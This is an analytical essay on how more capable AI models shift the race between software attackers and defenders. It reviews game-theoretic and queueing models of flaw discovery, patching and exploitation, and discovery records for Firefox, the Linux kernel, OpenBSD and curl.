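Security researchers traditionally report a flaw privately to the software's maker, who normally gets 90 days to fix it before the report becomes public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to protect defenders: attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker patches it before somebody else rediscovers it, and users have time to update before attackers find the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions. The paper argues that AI weakens all three. Two parties with the same model can find the same flaw independently, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

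### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues model the release of a new AI model as a game with three players. The AI laboratory moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it. Zero weeks means symmetric access. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both.

The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. In every round, each side takes one action on one flaw. The defender can try to find the flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker can try to find the flaw, build an exploit, use an exploit it already has, or diff a shipped patch. Each attempt to find, build, write, test or diff succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model, and either side can repeat a failed attempt the next week. Shipping always succeeds.

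In each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the defender suffers damage equal to the share of machines without the patch. After the patch ships, that share falls by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches zero after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues base this rate on the average time software companies take to fix a flaw, which the security company Edgescan puts at 63 days. Defender welfare is the negative of total damage, minus a small penalty for each defensive action, so a welfare of −13 is roughly as bad as thirteen weeks of attacks when no machines are patched.

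### How long each path takes

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so the expected length of a path is the sum of 1/p over its steps. With GPT-4o on both sides, the attacker needs 1/0.07 + 1/0.04, or about 39 weeks, for a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.07 + 1/0.09 + 1/0.12 + 1, or about 35 weeks, to ship a patch. The table shows this calculation for the five models that Landolt and colleagues rated, assuming a single flaw and no patch diffing.

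| AI model on both sides | Find flaw | Build exploit | Write patch | Test patch | Weeks until exploit works | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until all machines have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39 | 35 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 23 | 21 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14 | 15 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
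| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7 | 10 | 19 |

Landolt and colleagues write that the attacker has an exploit before the defender has a patch. Their probabilities support this only for the three newer models. With GPT-4o and o4-mini, the defender ships a patch first on average, because those models were much worse at building exploits than at writing patches. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attacker's path shortened by a factor of 5.6 and the defender's, to a shipped patch, by a factor of 3.4.

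Installation takes nine weeks whichever model is used, so its share of the defender's total time rises from a fifth with GPT-4o to almost half with Mythos Preview. If AI were perfect and every step succeeded on the first try, the attacker would have an exploit after two weeks, and the patch would ship after four and be installed on the last machine after thirteen.

### Equal access in the game

When attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defender welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. The rise in attacks probably does little extra damage because a stronger defender ships protection sooner, so more of the attacks come after the population has installed part of it.

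If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. From this the paper concludes that the gap between the two sides' models matters to the defender, but the level of capability they share does not.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. For a single flaw with no time limit, the table's probabilities also give the chance that the attacker is ready before the patch ships, and the expected number of weeks of attack before then. With GPT-4o on both sides, the chance is 47% and the expected period is 10.4 weeks. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the chance rises to 69%, but the expected period falls to 4.2 weeks. The rollout that follows adds at most four units of damage in either case. So with the better model the attacker is ready before the patch more often, but one flaw does less harm because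 the patch also ships sooner.

The 48-week limit partly explains why the paper finds almost no improvement in welfare. In the case with two flaws, a defender with GPT-4o who works on one at a time needs about 69 weeks to ship both patches. The game ends at week 48 and excludes any later damage, which makes the weak model look better than it would in a longer game. The cutoff is defensible if a new AI model arrives within a year and changes the odds anyway.

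### How far to trust the probabilities

Landolt and colleagues used five instances of GPT-5.1 to estimate the step probabilities, rather than measuring them. The instances played a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each read the same test results for the five models and estimated the weekly chance of success at each step. The researchers report the average and the spread of these estimates, then draw 150 random sets of probabilities from within that spread for each new release. A head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

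That range measures how much five personas of one AI model disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Such an error could change who finishes first. If the weekly chance of building an exploit with Mythos Preview were 14% instead of 26%, attacker and defender would finish at the same time.

Patch diffing looks too slow in the game. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% weekly chance of turning a patch into an exploit, which means it would take about three and a half weeks on average. In the PHP incident, outsiders needed less than a day. No step in the game can take less than a week, so the game cannot represent the hours after a release, when diffing is most dangerous. However, the paper finds that its results hardly depend on the diffing probability, because building an exploit from scratch is about as likely to succeed. The results depend much more on how fast users install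 patches. When 45% or more of machines update each week, diffing nearly disappears as a route of attack, because few targets remain by the time an exploit is ready.

The game also favors the defender in how it uses Edgescan's 63-day figure. That figure is an average, and many fixes take longer. In the game, the last machine updates nine weeks after release and the average machine after five, so matching Edgescan's average would require a rollout about twice as slow.

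The game's most important omission is the company's head start. Both sides start in the same week, but premise 2 of the defenders' argument is that the company can search its code before anybody else sees it. If both sides have Mythos Preview but the company starts on a single flaw eight weeks earlier, the chance that the attacker is ready first falls from 69% to 16%. If the company fixes a flaw before releasing the code, nobody has to install a patch either. The game therefore describes flaws in software that people already use, which is where the objection from rising capability applies, and we can learn little from it about new code.

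Finally, the game has at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too fast beyond that, while Mozilla had 271 to fix in one round. A real company works on many flaws in parallel, and so does an attacker with many copies of a model. We can't tell from this game which of them gains more from working in parallel, and the question remains open.

### How long a head start has to be

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with simultaneous release, this raises defender welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. It achieves more than 90% of the benefit of a permanent head start. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

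The length depends on how much delay costs the laboratory, and there are no public data on that. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and picked one at which the choice was neither trivial nor extreme. The doubling from 12 to 24 weeks comes from the rule that each side works on one flaw at a time. Their result supports giving defenders a period of months but, as they acknowledge, not a particular number of months.

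A laboratory also controls only its own model. The head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model from anywhere, and a competitor's open-weight model is a likely source. If open-weight models take six months to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws and building exploits, defenders get the full 24 weeks. If they take three months, defenders get about half that. After 13 weeks, a company working on one flaw has about an 80% chance of having shipped a patch, but only a 4% chance that every machine has installed it. This lag is in cyber capabilities and may differ from the lag on general tests.

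A head start of this kind exists only while models are improving, because on a capability plateau attackers eventually catch up with the best available model and the laboratory has nothing better to give defenders early. The game covers a single release, but its logic extends to a series. If each new model goes to defenders 24 weeks early and a better one arrives every 17 weeks, attackers are always at least one generation behind. Rising capability then keeps defenders ahead, although the objection treats it as a problem for them. But this is no longer equal access, and it requires every leading laboratory to do the same.

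### When flaws keep arriving

Landolt's game begins with a fixed handful of flaws, whereas *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) describes an organization whose programmers and suppliers keep adding new ones. AI multiplies the rate at which the organization finds flaws in the pool of hidden ones, and the findings join a queue for repair. The queue grows without limit if usable findings arrive faster than the staff can fix them.

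In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 hidden flaws, adds 10 a month, and finds 1% of the pool each month, so the pool stays level. A better AI model raises the share found each month to 8%. Findings jump to 80 a month, then fall back toward 10 as the pool shrinks toward 125. If the company can fix 20 a month, its backlog of known flaws grows to about 500 in two years and takes more than seven years to clear. If it can fix 40 a month, the backlog peaks at about 180 and clears in a little over two years.

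In the long run, a company cannot find more flaws than its code acquires, so a better model causes a temporary surge of work. The overload becomes permanent only if something else happens, such as AI coding tools adding flaws faster or another capability jump coming before the last backlog has cleared. Doubling repair capacity matters so much in the example because it determines whether the company clears its backlog before the next model arrives.

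Faghani adds that an overloaded team is worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. A team that can assess all its findings repairs the most dangerous flaws first. Beyond that capacity, triage (sorting findings by urgency) gets worse as the load rises. If its quality falls in proportion, a team with three times the findings it can handle sorts them a third as well, and the model's measure of exposure triples for the same list of flaws.

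Faghani tested the model on simulated networks of 260 systems in which a break-in can spread from one system to the next. With discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling repair capacity brought an importance-weighted measure of compromised systems to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% brought it to 0.83, and doing both brought it to 0.62. Faghani's abstract states that in networks built around a few hubs, separating systems can reduce the spread of compromise more than faster repair does. In these figures, which come from that kind of network, doubling repair capacity reduced compromise more than weakening connections did. The networks and all the rates are synthetic, so the results show how the model behaves and can't be used to decide where an organization should spend its money.

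*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever comes first. Attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open. In the paper's example without AI, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes everything four times faster, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but attackers exploit 8.24 per unit of time. If only attackers have AI, they exploit 13.23.

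The paper's figure for exploited flaws is too low. If the backlog stays constant, as many flaws must leave it as enter, so with five arriving and at most 2.5 patched, attackers must exploit at least 2.5. This error does not affect the fourfold rise, because making every process four times faster makes the same events happen four times as often.

But the bad result depends on assuming that AI also speeds up the arrival of new flaws. Under the same rules, if AI speeds up patching and exploiting fourfold while five flaws still arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch ten and attackers exploit only about 0.1, so equal access turns a losing defender into a winning one. The question for real software is whether AI speeds up patching more than it speeds up the creation of flaws.

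Yun and colleagues also compared their queue model with repair data on 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than they would be if each flaw had a constant weekly chance of repair. This counts against the weekly probabilities in *The Oracle's Gambit*, and against any model that describes repair by the average repair time, because attackers can concentrate on the flaws that stay open longest.

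### When attackers multiply, or attacks become cheap

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* extends the queue model to account for the way an unpatched flaw can attract more attackers as word of it spreads. Each active attacker draws in others at some rate, then exploits the flaw once and leaves, so the number of attackers grows if newcomers arrive faster than others leave. Defenders have to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of patches. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

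In the paper's baseline, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have 0.20 of spare patching capacity, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, spare patching capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attackers now grow faster than defenders discover flaws, the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws would still be exploited a limited number of times, but a few would stay hidden from defenders long enough, while attackers multiplied, to make the average infinite.

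This result also depends on the assumption that AI doubles the rate at which attackers recruit one another but not the rate at which each one finishes and leaves, which more than triples their net growth. An attacker with better AI would presumably finish sooner too. If that rate also doubles, net growth is 0.30, defenders stay ahead on both counts, and the expected number of exploits per flaw falls from 34 to about 7. Endless growth is also unrealistic because attackers and targets run out. The paper includes a version in which interest in a flaw fades with time and the average stays finite.

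The number of attackers can grow through AI agents rather than more people. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* cites a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a printer-management program, in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The attacker took control of a first machine in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

For a given budget, the paper advises defenders to keep their discovery rate equal to their spare patching capacity. Improving the faster of the two achieves little while the slower one limits the rate of repair.

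In the deterrence model from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker gives up once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches the threshold θ = v·r / c_A. The repair rate measures how fast the defender ends a compromise after a break-in, so it covers emergency response as well as patching.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the attacker's cost of effort, c_A. In the paper's sample case, the threshold is 4 when c_A is 1, and rises to 32 if AI cuts c_A to an eighth. A defender who was just strong enough to deter the attacker must then become eight times stronger to keep doing so, for example by making both discovery and repair 2.8 times faster.

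Under this formula, if AI doubles the attacker's search rate and halves the cost of effort, the threshold quadruples. Equal access is then neutral for a defender whose discovery and repair rates both double. If discovery doubles but repair cannot speed up because the business has to stay open during repairs, the defender's position relative to the threshold halves, and a defender who lost 10% of the time now loses 36%.

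When attacks are very cheap, deterrence may cost more than it saves. In the paper's example with the attack cost at an eighth, the defender does best to spend all extra money on faster repair. The attacker still gets in about 73% of the time, but the expected time under compromise is 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can spend only on discovery. The paper concerns AI systems such as assistants that read documents and use tools. Its numbers are illustrative, so the relationship between the quantities is more useful than the specific values.

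### Watching many doors at once

Not every defense consists of removing flaws. A company also watches for intruders at every point where they might enter, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono models what happens as the number of such points, N, increases. At the start of an AI arms race, when a fixed capacity for analyzing warnings has to cover all of them, the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI relative to one more unit of the defender's is

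R₀ = α·N / [δ₀·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ₀ the strength of the defender's, s the defender's capacity to process warnings, and γ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which a warning at one entry point helps to detect attacks at the others. A value below 1 favors the defender.

If α is 0.5 and δ₀·s is 1, a company with one entry point has a ratio of 0.5. With ten entry points, the ratio is 5 if no warnings are shared, 0.91 if half are shared, and 0.5 again if all are shared. Equal AI can therefore favor the attacker or the defender, depending on how well the company shares warnings across its entry points.

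Bono argues that a complex attack run by AI touches more entry points and so leaves more evidence to connect. A determined attacker can switch to a simpler attack at a single point, which is less powerful but harder to notice. In a supply-chain attack, where the company installs software that somebody tampered with at the supplier, sharing warnings helps only once the intruder begins to act inside the company. The model leaves out repair times, so it cannot show whether a company that notices the intruder can remove the cause.

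### Where the models agree

Most of the disagreement among these papers comes down to which processes AI speeds up and which it leaves alone.

| Model | AI speeds up | AI leaves alone | Result when both sides have better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | Finding, exploiting, diffing, writing and testing patches | Installation | More attacks, similar damage |
| Yun and colleagues | New flaws, exploiting, patching | Nothing | Same share of flaws exploited, but four times as many per unit of time |
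| *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* | Recruiting attackers, discovery, patching | New flaws, the speed of each attacker | More exploits per flaw, possibly without limit |
| Faghani | Discovery, exploit development | Repair capacity | A long backlog and worse triage |

If AI sped up everything by the same factor, including the arrival of flaws and the installation of patches, events would come faster but the outcome for each flaw would stay the same. A uniform speedup is therefore weak support for the claim that equal access favors defenders. To gain, defenders need AI to improve repair and installation more than attacks, or to leave the supply of new flaws roughly unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe's contest result, that more search on both sides eventually favors the defender, relies on a fixed stock of flaws and on fixes that take effect immediately.

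For Firefox, which updates automatically and often and whose team can search new code before release, the race models are less discouraging than their headline results. For an organization that takes months to install a patch, they are discouraging under almost any assumptions, because a better shared AI model speeds up attackers but leaves most of the organization's own delay in place. Reducing that delay would help the organization even if AI stopped improving.

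Engineered pathogens, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave as a case where AI does not favor defense, fit the same framework, but repair is much slower. A new vaccine has to pass trials in people, factories have to make it, and health services have to deliver it to each person. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and reaching most of the world took much longer. AI could make vaccine design considerably faster without removing most of that delay. An attacker with the same AI also needs laboratory skill and materials, which may slow an attack more than anything does in software, but once a pathogen is spreading, defenders have no fix as quick as a software update. Defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen, such as air filtration and protective equipment, avoid the race because people can put them in place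 beforehand.

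## Discovery records: do the flaws in a program run out?

The contest and race models leave one quantity to be measured, which is how fast the flaws in a real program run out as people search for them. In the earlier formula this is J, the number of flaws per month that better models bring within reach. Researchers looked for depletion long before AI could read code, and found it slow at best. In 2026, newer AI models searched programs that older models had already searched, and in Firefox they found many flaws the older models had missed. This supports the objection from rising capability, although the records rarely show whether the gain came from a smarter model, a better harness or a larger budget.

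### Depletion before capable AI

Suppose each remaining flaw in a program has the same small chance of discovery every month. The number of discoveries per month is then proportional to the number of flaws left, and it falls along an exponential curve as people fix what they find:

discoveries per month = N·b·e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at release, b is the monthly discovery rate for each flaw, and t is the number of months since release. If the curve falls, a researcher can estimate N from it. If it stays flat, the program has so many flaws that fixing them doesn't noticeably reduce the number left.

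Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, applied this test to the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version it affected. He ran regressions on quarterly discoveries for four products (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and found no significant decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 flaws that he could date produced a falling curve, but he expected pooling to exaggerate depletion, partly because recent products were too new to show any old flaws. Even on that curve, finding half of the flaws would take roughly two and a half years.

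Rescorla drew a harsh conclusion. Publishing a flaw along with its patch lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't updated, while keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv is the damage from its secret use before publication, and C_pub is the damage afterwards. If secret use does a quarter as much damage as public use, p has to exceed 80%. If the stock of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero. The argument is weaker for a browser that updates itself, because fast updates make C_pub small.

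Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws. If more people search each year, the number of flaws found can stay constant even as fewer remain.

The ICAT index also often failed to record that a flaw was present in older versions of a program. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by tracing each flaw through the source code history of OpenBSD, whose developers have long put security first. Their records from May 1998 to November 2005 covered 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the code at the start of that period.

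Reports of those 87 old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second (this count excludes one flaw), a drop too large to attribute to chance. But half of the 87 took more than 2.6 years to be found. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven standard reliability models to the dates, and only one, a logarithmic model, passed their tests. It estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which implies that about 42 were left. That estimate should be treated with caution, because the standard logarithmic model describes a total that keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had found faster depletion in a smaller set of OpenBSD data, but he later told readers to use the slower estimate.

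Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily safer. Projecting the Firefox trend forward in 2020 would not have predicted the 271 fixes that came from one AI evaluation six years later, because the trend reflected only what searchers could find in that decade.

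None of these studies could separate a decline in remaining flaws from a decline in effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that across 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, the number of people writing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The same held for Tomcat, a web server program. A year with few fixes might therefore mean that few flaws remained or that few people were working on them.

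### The cost of the next flaw

Fuzzing gives cleaner evidence, because the researcher controls the effort. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated adding machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so a flaw found after eight minutes on one machine counts as found after one minute on eight. The results are optimistic because this method assumes that the machines coordinate perfectly.

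They found that a company needs twice as many machines to find the same flaws twice as fast. But to find more flaws in the same time, it has to multiply its machines for each additional flaw, perhaps doubling them. The number of new flaws therefore grows with the logarithm of the budget.

Under these rules, a well-funded defender who goes first is in a strong position. Suppose the browser company fuzzes its code on 100 machines and fixes every flaw it finds. The criminal group, running the same fuzzer on ten machines for the same time, would mostly find flaws that the company has already fixed. In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five critical flaws. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance of a find with 5 million machines at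 about 15% or less, which looks too low, since their own logarithmic rule gives an expected 0.75 finds. Even at 0.75, the attacker would need twice as many machines as Google and could expect to find less than one flaw on average.

This is the best measured support for the premise that defenders win by spending more, but it holds only while both sides use the same searcher. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security company AISLE, makes the opposing case. AISLE accepts that the number of flaws is finite but says that the industry is nowhere near exhausting them, because each gain in capability "exposes a new tail behind it". AISLE's example is OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library where a decade of automated testing has kept finding flaws. The company gains if customers believe that the work never ends, but the OpenSSL record doesn't depend on its motives.

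*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) doubts that the supply of flaws is limited in any useful sense. It uses the theory of computation to consider whether flaws could be "dense" in the way that fractions are, with another always lying between any two. A single version of Firefox has a fixed length and can contain only so many flaws, so the practical limit on finding them all is cost. If that cost is more than anyone will pay, the finite supply helps defenders only if attackers can't afford to search it either.

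### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's p, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw, also matters in the contest models, where the attacker's gain depends on how much two searches overlap. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured p for more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only when two different parties reported it, and they removed duplicates that Google's testing system generated.

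| Software | Share of flaws that a second party also reported |
|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All data | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The timing suggests that people often look in the same place at once, perhaps because of a new technique or a piece of news. In 2014, Google and a Finnish security company found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years.

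The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, got lower figures from a different kind of data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Andy Bogart, studies about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and exploits from 2002 to 2016. It defines the collision rate as the share of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose within a given time. The news site CyberScoop reports that the study found a rate of 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If others had found and disclosed 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, the rate would have reached 56% after 14 years. The lower actual rate is a sign that the flaws that survive the early years are harder to find.

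The blogger hboeck objected that nobody can know the collision rate without seeing every zero-day every group holds. He is right that the 5.7% leaves out flaws that a second party found and kept secret, so the true collision rate must be higher. The data from Herr and colleagues have a similar gap, since criminals don't report their finds to Google.

These rates are for people with different skills and habits. Two parties running the same AI model should find the same flaws more often, which favors the defender in the contest models. The PHP flaw that two members of the OpenAI-led consortium found independently is one example.

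### Estimating what is left from two searches

The overlap between two searches also gives a way to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. For a program,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

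where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that the two searches find and m is the number that both find. If each search finds 50 flaws and 25 of them are the same, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. The two searches have found 75 different flaws, so about 25 remain.

The formula assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. This assumption easily fails for software. The table shows the results for some invented cases, using the earlier example of a browser with 1,000 flaws, of which an old model can reach 300 and a new one 500.

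| Two searches | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimate | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all flaws equally hard | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Same model twice, half the flaws easy and half hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 | 100 |
| Old model twice | 200 | 200 | 133 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Old model, then new model | 200 | 385 | 190 | 405 | 1,000 |
| Old model, then new model after the first 200 fixes | 200 | 195 | 0 | None | 1,000 |

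In the second row, each search has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one, as in the earlier section. Both searches find most of the easy flaws, so the overlap is large and the estimate is 61 instead of 100. A company that ran one model twice and compared the lists would think it had found nearly all the flaws.

In the third row, the old model's two searches overlap as the formula requires, and the estimate of 300 is correct for the flaws that this model can reach. It leaves out the other 700. In the fourth row, the stronger model finds 95% of those 300 flaws but only half of the 200 others within its reach. The estimate rises to 405, which is still below the 500 flaws the new model could find with more searching, and well below the true total of 1,000. When the second searcher is more capable, the formula at best measures the second searcher's reach.

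The last row matches what companies do. They fix the first model's findings before the second model searches the code, so the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer. This is why nobody can estimate the number of flaws left in Firefox from the 22 found in one scan and the 271 found in the next. An estimate would require running the newer model on the version of Firefox that the older one searched and counting how many of the 22 it finds again. If it missed some, that would also suggest that a stronger model doesn't always find everything a weaker one does.

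### Firefox under successive models

Firefox comes closest to a test of the objection, because one team searched the same program with two models from the same developer. Starting in February 2026, Mozilla's engineers used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, the scan produced 112 separate reports, and the team confirmed 22 of them as security flaws. Fourteen of those were high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

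The evaluation with Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) rates 180 of them as high-severity, which it describes as flaws that an attacker could exploit when a user merely visits a malicious page. That is 66% of the total, against 64% for the Opus scan. The share would have dropped if the first model had found the serious flaws and left mostly minor ones. The software developer Simon Willison noted that one of the flaws Mozilla described had been in the code for 20 years and another for 15. Generations of fuzzers and human researchers had therefore also missed them.

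Willison also reproduces Mozilla's chart of security fixes per month. The monthly number ranged from 17 to 31 in 2025 and averaged 21.5. In 2026 it was 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Of the April fixes, 271 followed the Mythos evaluation, and the other 152 are about seven times the 2025 average.

These figures are hard to compare with later ones because Mozilla has changed how it counts flaws. A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed flaw. Mozilla's security bulletin for Firefox 150 had only 41 CVE entries because three of them each bundled many memory errors together, according to The Next Web. Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate entry for every flaw that its own staff find, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox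 has also released new versions more often since September 2026, so each release covers less time.

Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, reports 167 flaws in the bulletin for Firefox 159 (27 October 2026), 108 of them of high severity. Counted flaw by flaw, that is fewer fixes than the Mythos evaluation alone contributed to Firefox 150. Comparing only the number of bulletin entries, which rose from 41 to 167, would wrongly suggest that Firefox was getting worse.

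The monthly pace may have fallen, but this is less certain. The release with 167 fixes came two weeks after the previous one. At that rate, Mozilla would fix about 330 flaws a month, a fifth fewer than in April and 15 times the monthly rate in 2025. One release can't establish a trend, but this one rules out the idea that the April fixes left few flaws to find.

After Mythos Preview had searched Firefox, another developer's model found more flaws there. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, dates those finds to the months since April, after Mozilla had shipped the 271 fixes.

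The counts of 22, 271 and 81 don't show that jumps in capability have begun to add fewer flaws, because the 81 are only what one outside company contributed. Mozilla's own team was responsible for 102 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 alone. Some of the flaws may also lie in code that programmers added after April, in which case they belong to C, the supply from new code, and not to J. Anybody with access to the fixes could settle this with Ozment and Schechter's method, by tracing each flaw to the version that introduced it and counting separately the ones that were already there when Mythos Preview searched.

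Firefox 159 also shows that two searches of the same program can find different kinds of flaws. All 41 flaws that OpenAI reported were high-severity, but none of them let an attacker escape from the sandbox. Mozilla's team reported 12 of the 13 flaws that did, and an independent researcher reported the other. An attacker who needed one flaw in the page-drawing code and another in the sandbox would have found only the first in OpenAI's list. The difference may be due more to where each team chose to look than to what its tools could find.

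### The Linux kernel, OpenBSD and curl

Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University, and his undergraduate students searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He described the work in a keynote at Black Hat 2026, a security conference. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, the team had found about 300 flaws with earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models, and its benchmark was a newspaper report that Mythos had found 479.

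They attributed the difference to the workflows around Mythos rather than the model itself. They built similar workflows for three GPT models, and the count rose to about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known flaws, it reached about 1,000. At that point the team could not keep up with the discoveries, because reporting a flaw responsibly means investigating it in detail and proposing a fix.

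If these numbers are right, older models with a better harness found more flaws than a newer model's published total. But the totals don't show whether the 600 include the original 300, or how many of the 479 the students' models also found, and the two groups may have used different standards for what counts as a flaw. Any later record will also face Rescorla's problem with effort in a new form. Once people can't write up flaws as fast as models find them, a flat count in the public databases may reflect the reporting bottleneck rather than a kernel running out of flaws.

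OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, EconoTimes reports. Reproducing a vulnerability means triggering one that somebody has already found, so these figures don't measure how many unknown ones are left.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, the system that had shown the clearest depletion in 2006. Sanfilippo used the same flaw to argue that intelligence limits a search. The flaw entered the code near the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unnoticed throughout that period and for two decades afterwards, even though OpenBSD's developers audit their code more carefully than most. A single flaw doesn't contradict Ozment and Schechter's finding that old flaws were becoming rarer, but it shows that the remaining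 ones included some that human auditors were unlikely ever to find.

Mythos found one confirmed flaw in curl, a program that countless other products use to transfer data over the internet. Curl is much smaller than a browser or an operating system kernel, and its developers have fuzzed it for years. Given the model's success elsewhere, it probably found so little because few flaws within its reach remained, not because it was bad at searching C code. Curl is therefore the best evidence here that a well-kept program can come close to running out of flaws, as Holley expects Firefox to do. But this result covers only the flaws that one model can find. If a clearly stronger model also finds one flaw or none, the evidence that curl is running out of flaws will be much stronger. If it finds thirty, curl will resemble the third row of the table, where the old model seemed to have finished but 700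 flaws remained.

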